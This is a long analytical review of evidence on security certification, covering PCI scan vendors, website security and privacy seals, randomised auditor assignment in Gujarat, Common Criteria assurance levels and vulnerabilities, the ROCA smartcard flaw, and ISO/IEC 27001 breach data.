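The researchers tested six services that sold payment-card scans. The PCI Security Standards Council had approved four of them but not the other two. One approved service used another's scanning system, so the test covered only five systems. Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers identified the services by number.

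| Service | Price | Approved | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when certified | Found but left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 4 (same system as Scanner 1) | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
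| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Even Scanner 2 certified the shop with seven flaws, all mandatory to fix. Two left login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. No service found either of these or a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. None reported that customers' passwords could travel over an unencrypted connection.

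More expensive scans weren't reliably stricter. The $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one, and a company that shared the $2,995 service's system sold the same results for $495. But six services are too few to show how price relates to quality in general, or whether approved vendors do better than unapproved ones.

An earlier experiment tested security seals, which are images that a website displays to show visitors that a security company has scanned it for flaws. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten companies that sold seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. Most of the companies made the image invisible if a site didn't fix a flaw in time, so visitors couldn't tell a failed site from one that had never bought a seal. The most widely used seal, Norton Secured, stayed visible even when the scan had found flaws.

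The researchers built a shop with twelve flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the ten companies. The other two required proof of a real business. One of the flaws was malware (harmful software), which only four of the eight claimed to look for, so the other four could find at most eleven.

Of the eight companies, two found none of the eleven flaws, five found three or four each, and the best found five. Only half found a textbook case of SQL injection. Four looked for malware and two found it, one of them only after the researchers gave it access to the server's files. All eight missed the same four flaws, so a shop with those flaws could have displayed every seal.

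### Missed flaws and ignored flaws

A certifier may pass an insecure site because it can't find the flaws, or because it finds them and passes the site anyway. Better pay or a stricter regulator could quickly fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

Some flaws are hard to find from outside. The payment-card scanners each sent BuggyCart between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them attempts to trigger the flaws they missed. Rahaman and colleagues tried four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws that all the payment-card services had missed. One of the four found one of the two SQL injection flaws, and the other three found neither. Van Goethem and colleagues tried three popular scanners on their own shop, and these found five or six of the eleven flaws, little better than the best seal company.

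Scanners can also fail a site over harmless code. The shop's currency menu caused Scanner 2 to report an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist. The researchers had to rewrite the menu's code to get the certificate, while the two real injection flaws stayed in place.

Technical difficulty doesn't explain every result, however. The two seal companies that found nothing had run only basic tools that list open network ports and look for certain files. Those tools aren't designed to find flaws in a web shop, so the companies could have done better with more suitable ones.

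The clearest evidence of leniency is that four of the six payment-card services certified the BuggyCart shop without requiring it to fix a flaw that all six had noticed. Its database was open to connections from anywhere on the internet, which is an automatic failure under the scanning guidelines.

According to the paper's abstract, all six services broke the guidelines, but the body puts the number at five. The detailed results account for the difference. Five services had incomplete tests and also certified the shop despite having found at least one mandatory flaw. Scanner 2's test was incomplete too, missing seven mandatory flaws, but the service required a fix for every flaw it reported.

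Rahaman and colleagues suggest that vendors may be lenient in order to keep their customers. The experiment can't confirm this motive, because a vendor might sincerely have considered the open database a minor risk, even though the guidelines didn't leave that decision to the vendor.

The approved vendors had also passed the council's own test, on a site with known flaws. They may have done so by learning what a fixed test contains and tuning their scanners to it. When the researchers sent the council their results in May 2019, it replied that preventing this was a priority and that it kept changing its tests. It also said that it routinely warned vendors or removed them from its list after customers complained. That is more discipline than Murdoch and colleagues found among Common Criteria laboratories, although merchants who pass an easy scan have little reason to complain.

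Scans can confirm few of the answers merchants give in their questionnaires. The longest version had 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them. They found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, although a card brand may fine a merchant that suffers a breach while breaking the rules.

The BuggyCart experiments didn't include the on-site audits that the largest merchants undergo. An on-site assessor can inspect the database and interview staff, so the results don't apply to certificates based on those audits.

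### Live shops and the current scanning rules

A scanner that misses planted flaws does little harm if real shops seldom have them, so Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 live shops that took card payments to find out how common the flaws were. They used their own scanner, which checked for only 17 of the 29 flaws to avoid disrupting the sites. It found at least one flaw in 1,135 shops (94%), and 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented them from passing.

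The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 760 shops, was loading scripts from other companies' servers without a check that nobody had altered them. Scripts are small programs that run in a visitor's browser, so an attacker who takes over such a server can use them to steal card numbers. Other flaws were rarer, with 169 shops failing to send visitors to an encrypted connection and 59 leaving a database port open to the internet.

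The figure of 86% depends heavily on the script check. Since 520 shops (43%) had two or more disqualifying flaws, at least that many would still have failed without that check. False alarms seem rare, because a manual review of 100 randomly chosen shops found only one.

A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't know which shops held a valid certificate. They assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one. But many shops didn't need a scan at the time because they sent customers to a payment company's page or embedded that company's payment form in their own page, so some of the 1,203 may never have had one. The survey also had no comparison group of uncertified shops, so it shows that disqualifying flaws were common among shops that took cards, but not whether a certificate made such flaws less likely.

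According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), version 4 of the standard extended the quarterly scans to shops that redirect customers to a payment company or embed its form. The council said it did this because criminals were breaching such merchants "at alarming rates". The requirements for passing a scan are much the same as in 2019.

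Version 4 added two requirements for payment page security to these shops' questionnaire. In January 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council removed both after industry feedback, as it explained in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025). Each shop must now confirm instead that its site is not susceptible to script attacks. It can do this by using techniques such as those in the deleted requirements, according to the council's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants*.

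The quarterly scans remain, so a small shop's certificate rests on more outside testing than it did in 2019. But for the most common disqualifying flaw in the 2019 survey, the certificate still relies largely on what the shop reports about itself. The new rules also don't show that scanners have become better at finding flaws, and checking that would require another test like BuggyCart.

### Sites with seals and sites without

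The 2014 study of seals did include a comparison group. Van Goethem and colleagues searched the web for sites that displayed a seal from one of the ten companies and found 8,302, more than a third of them shops. For each, they looked for a site without a seal that was in the same category and within ten places of it in a popularity ranking, which gave them 2,238 matched pairs.

The researchers couldn't attack 4,476 websites without permission, so they looked for signs of careful maintenance that any visitor's browser can detect. One sign was hidden tokens in forms, which stop another website from sending a forged request in a logged-in customer's name. They visited the main page and up to ten other pages on each site.

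| Sign | Sites with a seal | Sites without | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies that scripts can't read | 42.3% | 30.0% | Yes, in favour of sites with seals |
| Tokens against forged requests | 6.4% | 11.9% | Yes, in favour of sites without |
| Protection against display inside another site | 3.7% | 5.1% | Yes, in favour of sites without |
| Cookies sent only over encrypted connections | 1.8% | 0.4% | No |
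| Forms that let an attacker remove encryption | 15.5% | 15.6% | No |

Four other signs either showed no difference or did not appear on any site. The researchers concluded that sites with seals were not systematically better maintained than similar sites without them.

The likelihood ratio shows how large these differences are. Among all the matched sites, 35% of those that used tokens had a seal, compared with 52% of those that didn't. The ratio is therefore about 0.7, meaning that a seal made it less likely that a site used tokens to block forged requests. For cookies that scripts can't read, the ratio was about 1.3, so a seal made them more likely. Neither ratio is far enough from 1 to change a visitor's judgment of a site much.

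It is not obvious which sign matters more. An earlier study by Vasek and Moore had linked unreadable cookies to a lower risk of some kinds of compromise, so the one significant result in favour of seals may matter more than a simple tally suggests. The matching was also rough, because two shops of similar popularity may differ in size, software and the value of what they store. Shop owners who feel more exposed may also be more likely to buy seals.

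The researchers also tested whether someone could break into sites with seals. They asked 1,000 such sites for permission to test them by hand, and nine agreed. A tester spent no more than eight hours on each, to imitate a moderately motivated attacker. Seven of the nine had severe flaws. On six, at least some of the flaws were easy to find, yet the seal companies had missed them. Four of the nine sites were shops, and in three of those the tester could set any price for an order.

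One shop with a seal certifying it as secure revealed a flaw before the testing began. When the researchers asked for permission through its contact form, the apostrophe in the word "don't" caused a database error, a classic sign of a SQL injection vulnerability.

Nine volunteers out of 1,000 are not a representative sample. Owners who agreed may have been unusually confident in their security or unusually worried about it. There were no similar tests on sites without a seal, so the result can't show whether sealed sites were easier or harder to break into. It does show that a seal didn't guarantee a site could withstand an attacker who had a day to work.

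The seal market was already changing during the study, as McAfee reduced its seal to a malware scan and GoDaddy rebranded its product. Web security was also at an early stage. None of the 4,476 sites used a Content Security Policy, a setting that limits which scripts a page may run.

### Auditors the client does not choose

These experiments found lenient certifiers but didn't try to change their incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat that changed auditors' incentives.

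Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards on paper were that auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

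Few people trusted the audit results. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average factory paid about $480, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Some auditors apparently took no measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also linked pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors earning about $1,050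 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers from the colleges also made unannounced measurements at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range.

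Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings at these factories were within the limits. The auditors wrongly reported another 29% as within the limits. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit (29 of every 44). Assuming they also passed every reading within the limit, a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, which raises the ratio to about 7. A pass became much better evidence of compliance, even though the regulator was using the same limits and the same kind of report.

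Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This strongly supports Anderson's view that incentives explain lax certification more than the character or skill of individual certifiers does.

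About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

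The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to fear an honest audit. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or the loss of their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for those slightly over it.

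Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for instance if the engineers who rechecked the auditors' readings began to collude with them.

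### From pollution to security

Security certifiers have the same conflict of interest, and the package would be easiest to copy in payment-card scanning. Merchants already have to get a scan, so they couldn't avoid a strict vendor by giving up the certificate. A bank or card brand could assign each merchant a scanning vendor, pay it from a common fund, and have another company rescan a random sample of sites that had passed. Scans cost a few hundred dollars a year, so the rescans would be cheap. They would catch a vendor that found an open database and passed the merchant anyway.

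They would be less useful against flaws that every scanner misses. A Gujarati auditor who wanted to measure water pollution could send a sample to a laboratory, but a scanning vendor may want to find an SQL injection flaw and still fail. A second scan with a similar tool would miss the same flaw, and both companies would appear accurate. A useful recheck would need a better method than the original test, such as manual testing by a skilled person or a site like BuggyCart with planted flaws. Either would cost more than repeating the scan, though better incentives might lead vendors to invest in better tools.

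Audits of processes, such as those for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, are harder still to recheck. Unlike engineers measuring the same waste water, who should get similar numbers, two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company manages its risks properly, so a fund couldn't easily base their pay on how closely their findings matched. A new auditor also has to learn how the client's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments may need to last longer than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing, which would give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

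Honest audits might also change behaviour less in security than they did in Gujarat. Factories there cut pollution because the regulator read the reports and could cut off their electricity. Most security certificates go to customers, who see only that the supplier passed and can't punish one that barely did. If certification is voluntary, a firm facing an honest auditor may drop the certificate. Its departure would make the certificate more informative without making the firm safer.

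Finally, security differs from pollution because attackers look for flaws the scanner missed, and they need only one way in. Halving the number of flaws on a website may therefore reduce breaches by much less than half, whereas halving the pollutants in waste water halves what reaches the river. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that independent selection, payment and rechecking can make certificates more accurate. Whether more accurate security certificates would also mean fewer breaches depends on how closely the flaws certifiers test for match the ones attackers use.

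## Certified websites and products compared with the rest

Van Goethem and colleagues compared signs of careful maintenance on websites with and without seals. Two large datasets contain measures closer to actual harm. One records which of half a million websites sent spam or spread spyware, and which had a privacy seal. The other matches products certified under the Common Criteria to publicly known vulnerabilities. Only the website data include an uncertified group, so only they can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

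### Privacy seals and bad conduct

In the 2000s, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, an arm of the Better Business Bureau, were the best-known sellers of privacy seals for American websites. Edelman compared their member lists with the most visited sites among customers of a large internet provider. He judged each site's behavior by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

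Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him an interest in people taking its ratings seriously.

| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and trustworthy | 874 | 284 |
| Certified and untrustworthy | 50 | 3 |
| Uncertified and trustworthy | 515,309 | 515,898 |
| Uncertified and untrustworthy | 13,148 | 13,196 |
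| Untrustworthy share of certified sites | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Untrustworthy share of uncertified sites | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.45 | 2.4 |

The last three rows are calculated from the counts. For example, 0.169% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.379% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.45. A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if this ratio is above 1, so sites with the TRUSTe seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

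A TRUSTe seal was only weak evidence against a site, because most members behaved well. A visitor who was 97.5% confident in a site should have lowered that to about 94.6% after seeing the seal. Someone who avoided every TRUSTe member would have missed about 17 good sites for each bad one.

Edelman used probit regressions to check whether TRUSTe's members looked worse only because they were unlike the average website. These regressions estimate how a yes-or-no outcome depends on several characteristics at once. With no other variables, the coefficient on TRUSTe certification was −0.356, which corresponds to an increase from 2.5% to 5.4% for a site with a 2.5% chance of being untrustworthy. Controlling for popularity and the type of web address (.com, .org or other) shrank the coefficient to −0.276, or an increase to 4.6% for the same site. Both coefficients were highly significant.

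Large interactive sites can also fail in more ways, since a site with no forms or downloads can't fail a test of its emails or software. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis on sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The coefficient shrank to −0.187, which would raise a 2.5% chance to about 3.8%, but it remained significant at the 5% level. Differences between the sites thus seem to explain a good part of the original gap but not all of it.

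The result for BBBOnLine is much less certain. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, about four fewer than expected if members were no better than uncertified sites. In that case, chance would produce three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time. None of the regressions showed a statistically significant advantage. Edelman writes that the advantage also holds among complex sites, but the coefficient in the published table is −0.439, which would mean that BBBOnLine members were worse. The minus sign may be a misprint, and the coefficient isn't statistically significant.

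### Why the two seals may have differed

The maximum fees were similar, at $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so price doesn't explain why one group of members looked better. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A dishonest company would have found that record harder to obtain than an honest one would, and Spence's theory requires this kind of difference in difficulty. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

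TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that listed only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe itself reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led to a member having to change its practices or undergo an on-site audit.

Strict checks limited how many sites BBBOnLine could certify, however. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau checked the some fifty thousand members of its separate "Reliability" programme less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than sites with the privacy seal. This fits the view that stricter checks attract better firms, although a comparison of two organisations can't establish it.

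Edelman's theory of slow-learning users also predicted that the quality of a certifier's members would decline over time. He collected TRUSTe's old member lists from the Internet Archive and checked how many sites on each list SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy.

| List | Members | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 2.2% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
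| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.2% |
| February 2005 | 1,263 | 2.9% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The absence of untrustworthy members in 1998 is weak evidence, because even a random group of 28 websites would probably have included at most one. Comparing 2000 with 2006 is more informative. Membership was about the same size in both years, but the number of untrustworthy members roughly doubled, from 26 to 53.

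SiteAdvisor didn't exist in 1998, so Edelman judged each site's past conduct by its conduct at the time of the study, which is a serious weakness in this evidence. A site that spammed its users in 2000 but had stopped by 2006 would count as trustworthy throughout. If many sites reformed like this, the early members were worse than they appear and the decline was smaller than it appears.

### TRUSTe's reply

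TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions in a blog post that September, after Edelman had released a first version of the paper. TRUSTe wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It added that its own programme would tend to err by trusting companies too much, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred by trusting them too little.

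Edelman compared only the sites TRUSTe had accepted, and these were still worse than average, so the rejection rate doesn't conflict with his result. The changes TRUSTe required could have improved these sites, since bad sites can improve and still be worse than the rest. But Edelman had no data on members before they joined, so his study can't show whether they did.

SiteAdvisor's strictness alone would also not explain the gap. SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to all the sites, so strict tests would have raised the untrustworthy share in both groups. They could explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor misjudged TRUSTe's members more often than other sites. This might have happened if the members' websites were more complex, but the gap persisted when Edelman compared complex sites with each other.

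TRUSTe's strongest objection is that Edelman measured conduct its seal had never covered. Neither certifier restricted the software a site could distribute or the number of emails it could send. One member, MaxMoolah, had a privacy policy that let it share addresses, so it could have followed all of TRUSTe's rules even though a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Edelman replied that users take such a seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests come closer to what they care about. Both can be right, because a certificate can correctly show that a site met a standard and still mislead people who don't know what the standard leaves out.

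TRUSTe also responded to Edelman's criticism of four named sites. It said that MaxMoolah and Direct Revenue had left the programme, that Webhancer would have to submit its tracking software to a new certification scheme, and that it had never certified FunWebProducts but had listed it by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that MaxMoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. He also found at least six near-identical sister sites of FunWebProducts on TRUSTe's list.

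The listing error might affect the statistics. If all seven of these sites were among the 50 untrustworthy members, removing them would reduce the untrustworthy share from 5.4% to 4.7%, which would still be almost twice the share among uncertified sites.

The study's main limitation for the question of security incidents is that it covers spam and spyware, which site owners distribute on purpose, whereas outsiders usually cause breaches. An honest shop may still be easy to hack. Edelman's data are good evidence that an easily obtained certificate can attract worse applicants, but they don't show how often certified sites were breached.

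### Assurance levels and known vulnerabilities

Common Criteria certification is far more demanding than a privacy seal, and the data on it concern security flaws. Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to find out whether products that had passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database.

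The database doesn't record which products are certified, so their software had to match names. Each vulnerability comes with standardised records of the affected products, which give the vendor, product name and version. For each certificate, the software first looked for records with the same vendor and a matching version number, ignoring minor updates, so that version 5.1.2 could match a record for version 5.1. It then compared the wording of the product names. If they were similar enough, it treated every vulnerability listed for the record as affecting the certified product.

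To test the method, two of the researchers independently checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates. They judged 89% of the matches correct.

The software found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). It could find vulnerabilities only for the 684 certificates (13%) that matched a product record, so these figures do not show that more than 90% of certified products are free of known flaws.

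About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so evaluators could hardly have looked them up. The other 41% were already in the database. Some vendors may have fixed these before the evaluation without changing the version number, but others had not. One vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was first certified.

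The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare levels of scrutiny. It runs from −1, when a higher rank on one measure always goes with a lower rank on the other, through 0, when there is no consistent relationship, to 1, when the two ranks always rise together. The researchers counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
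|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

The correlation between a product's overall assurance level and its number of published vulnerabilities was tiny and could easily be due to chance. Some individual requirements had statistically significant correlations with the number of vulnerabilities, but all were very weak. A buyer who chooses a product with a higher level shouldn't expect noticeably fewer published vulnerabilities.

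The correlation with severity is more encouraging. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less dangerous vulnerabilities, and chance is unlikely to explain this. Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, but "moderate" is more accurate, because a correlation of −0.28 means the assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity ranks. This result also rests on far fewer products, since only those with at least one known vulnerability have an average severity.

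In *SoK*, a survey of how evaluations fail, Patel (2026) offers a plausible reason for the weak link between certification and the numbers. According to Patel, a former Common Criteria evaluator, a laboratory evaluating a product against a standard product template searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, then tests whether an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit any it finds. The evaluation doesn't require skilled attackers to spend weeks on the product. The laboratory also tests security functions mostly one at a time, so it can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. Patel worked at one American laboratory and makes no claim about how common each failure is.

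### No uncertified products to compare

These correlations compare certified products only with each other, so they can't show whether an evaluated firewall has fewer flaws than an unevaluated one, and they yield no likelihood ratio. The near-zero correlation that Janovsky and colleagues found could mean that even the lowest assurance level makes products much safer and higher levels add little, or that certification makes no difference to the number of flaws at any level.

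The researchers made one rough comparison with uncertified software. The most common kinds of programming mistake in certified products, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, were similar to those another team had found in open-source projects. This doesn't show whether the two groups had similar numbers of mistakes.

A convincing comparison would need pairs of similar products, one certified and one not, with about the same number of users, so that differences in attention didn't hide any effect of certification. The published correlations have the same problem because they pool databases, firewalls and operating systems without adjusting for size or popularity, and a large operating system may collect hundreds of vulnerability entries whatever its certification level.

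The researchers also had to leave out smartcards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Their software found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smartcards. According to Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, smartcards account for 72% of active certificates at level 4 or above, so the correlations provide little evidence about the products that went through the strictest evaluations.

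Finally, the software counted every flaw in a product, even if the certificate covered only part of it. The evaluation of one certified network camera, for example, assumed that no attacker could reach its local network. The study would still count a flaw in the camera's network connection against the certificate, although the laboratory probably never tested that connection. That is reasonable for buyers, most of whom would expect a network camera's certificate to cover the network. But the results therefore combine flaws that evaluators missed with flaws outside the certificate's scope. *Chain of trust* reports cases in which vendors responded to a newly found flaw by narrowing the scope instead of fixing the product.

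### How one flaw spread through certified products

The correlations do not capture failures like the best-known one among certified smartcards, a flaw in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) announced the flaw in October 2017. It had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at level 5 or higher. An attacker could calculate a card's secret key from its public key without touching the card, and then sign documents as its owner.

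The cards used RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA card picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. The method is secure as long as nobody can work out p and q from N, which is practically impossible if the primes are large and random. Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen or more primes. The term in brackets is the remainder after dividing a power of 65537 by M. The card chose only k and a at random.

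This left too few possible primes. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but M takes up 219 of those bits. That leaves 37 bits for k and 62 for a, so the card was choosing from about 2^99 primes instead of roughly 2^256. Nemec, Sys and colleagues explain in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that an attacker who guesses the value of a correctly knows the remainder of the prime p after division by M, and can then find k with an established method. There were still too many values of a to try, but M was larger than the method needed. The researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of M, which left few enough guesses to be practical. Breaking a 1024-bit key cost at most about $80 of computing time, and a common 2048-bit key at most about $40,000.

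The flaw was also easy to see in the keys. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) describe working out the attack within a week from the limited details in the first announcement. Dividing a normal RSA key by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, but Infineon's keys always left 1 or 10.

Infineon said that the German information security agency, BSI, had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Yet Nemec and colleagues discovered the flaw without the program code, by studying large numbers of keys that the cards had produced. A laboratory could have run similar statistics, though it had less to examine because Infineon submitted its library for certification without readable source code. Nemec and colleagues argue that the rules encouraged this secrecy by giving a product extra credit if attackers would find its design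 hard to obtain. The secrecy also kept independent experts from finding the mistake for at least five years.

One flawed library could affect many certified products because of how manufacturers build smartcards. One company makes the chip, another may add an operating system, and a third adds the application for a passport or identity card. In composite evaluation, the laboratory that evaluates the finished card relies on the chip's existing certificate. The laboratory checks that the card uses the chip as instructed, but doesn't evaluate the chip again. This avoids much duplicated work, but any mistake in the chip's evaluation carries over to the card.

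Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA flaw and found another 119 that referred to one of those 16. Some of the 119 products may not have been vulnerable, since a card can use a chip without using its RSA key generator. In *Chain of trust*, more certified products relied on an Infineon chip with the flawed library than on any other product. Seventy-seven referred to it, directly or through another product.

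The flaw affected 800,000 Estonian identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The authority put the worldwide total at one billion chips or more. In June 2017, an Austrian company had circulated a warning to European governments that named two affected card products and a supplier that had built on the chip, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

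A researcher who counts ROCA once per certificate would record dozens of failures, although they all came from one mistake. Standard significance tests assume that failures are independent, so using them on this count would greatly overstate the evidence about evaluations in general. Similarly, splitting an order between two certified suppliers reduces a buyer's risk less if both suppliers' cards contain the same chip, because a single flaw can break both.

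Later work by the same group suggests that a flaw like ROCA could happen again. *Chain of trust* estimates that a serious flaw in the most widely used component in a group of related products could spread to about 70% of those products on average. These components also tended to have higher assurance levels than others, so the most widespread failures could come from the products that evaluators examined most closely. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, again found that at least 10% of all certified products relied on about a dozen components.

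In March 2026, Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda, two members of the group, presented an updated map of 5,780 certified products and 3,007 references between them. Ten products were inside 16% of all active certified smartcards, down from 23% in November 2023. A mistake in evaluating one of those ten could still undermine many other certificates. The newer studies trace these dependencies but don't repeat the comparison of assurance levels with vulnerabilities, so the near-zero correlation from the original study is still the group's main evidence on whether stricter evaluation means fewer flaws.

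## Breach rates of certified and audited organisations

Buyers' greatest fear is that a supplier will lose their data, and spam and published vulnerabilities measure that risk only indirectly. Studies that directly compare the breach rates of firms with and without ISO/IEC 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports are hard to find. Researchers have done more careful work on related questions, such as whether hospitals had fewer breaches after declaring that they met a federal standard, and whether companies are safer when their auditors test computer systems more thoroughly.

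### Direct evidence on certificate holders

PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* reports that none of the companies with the largest breaches of those years held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate at the time. PECB sells training and certification for ISO standards, so it has an interest in this result.

The result means little unless we know how many similar companies were certified. If 3% of large companies were certified and certification made no difference to their security, a list of 20 breached companies would include no certified company 54% of the time. PECB also suggests that the breached companies either had no security management system of this kind or had not implemented it properly. By that reasoning, no breach could count against the standard, because any breached company would be assumed to have applied it badly.

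Pandey's thesis on ISO/IEC 27001 compares certified and uncertified organisations involved in 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the parts of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. But every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so it can't give a breach rate for either group. Edelman's test would also need organisations without a breach. The German survey by Mirtsch and colleagues included only certified firms, so it can't compare them with uncertified ones.

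One study of Norwegian electricity grid operators examined the effect of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on their technical security, but not on breaches. According to the summary published by NTNU, a Norwegian university, the analysis predicts a significant positive effect for small operators and a negative effect for large ones. The result for medium-sized operators was inconclusive. This may be because small operators had few security procedures before an auditor asked for them, while large ones diverted skilled staff to paperwork. That explanation is a guess, but a similar pattern appears among hospitals.

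The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which questions organisations in repeated waves, may provide the best raw data for a direct comparison. In the fourth wave, 45% of businesses held an ISO/IEC 27001, Cyber Essentials or Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, and 15% held ISO/IEC 27001. The survey aims partly to find out how security measures affect the likelihood and impact of incidents, according to Harmony's catalogue entry for the data, *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey*. Researchers can get the first three waves from the UK Data Archive.

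Even with these data, a comparison of incident rates by certificate would be hard to interpret. Some 79% of the organisations in wave four reported an incident in the previous 12 months, according to the news article *Survey shows improved cyber security in larger businesses*. With a share this high, many of the incidents must have been minor, so a useful comparison would have to count only those that did harm.

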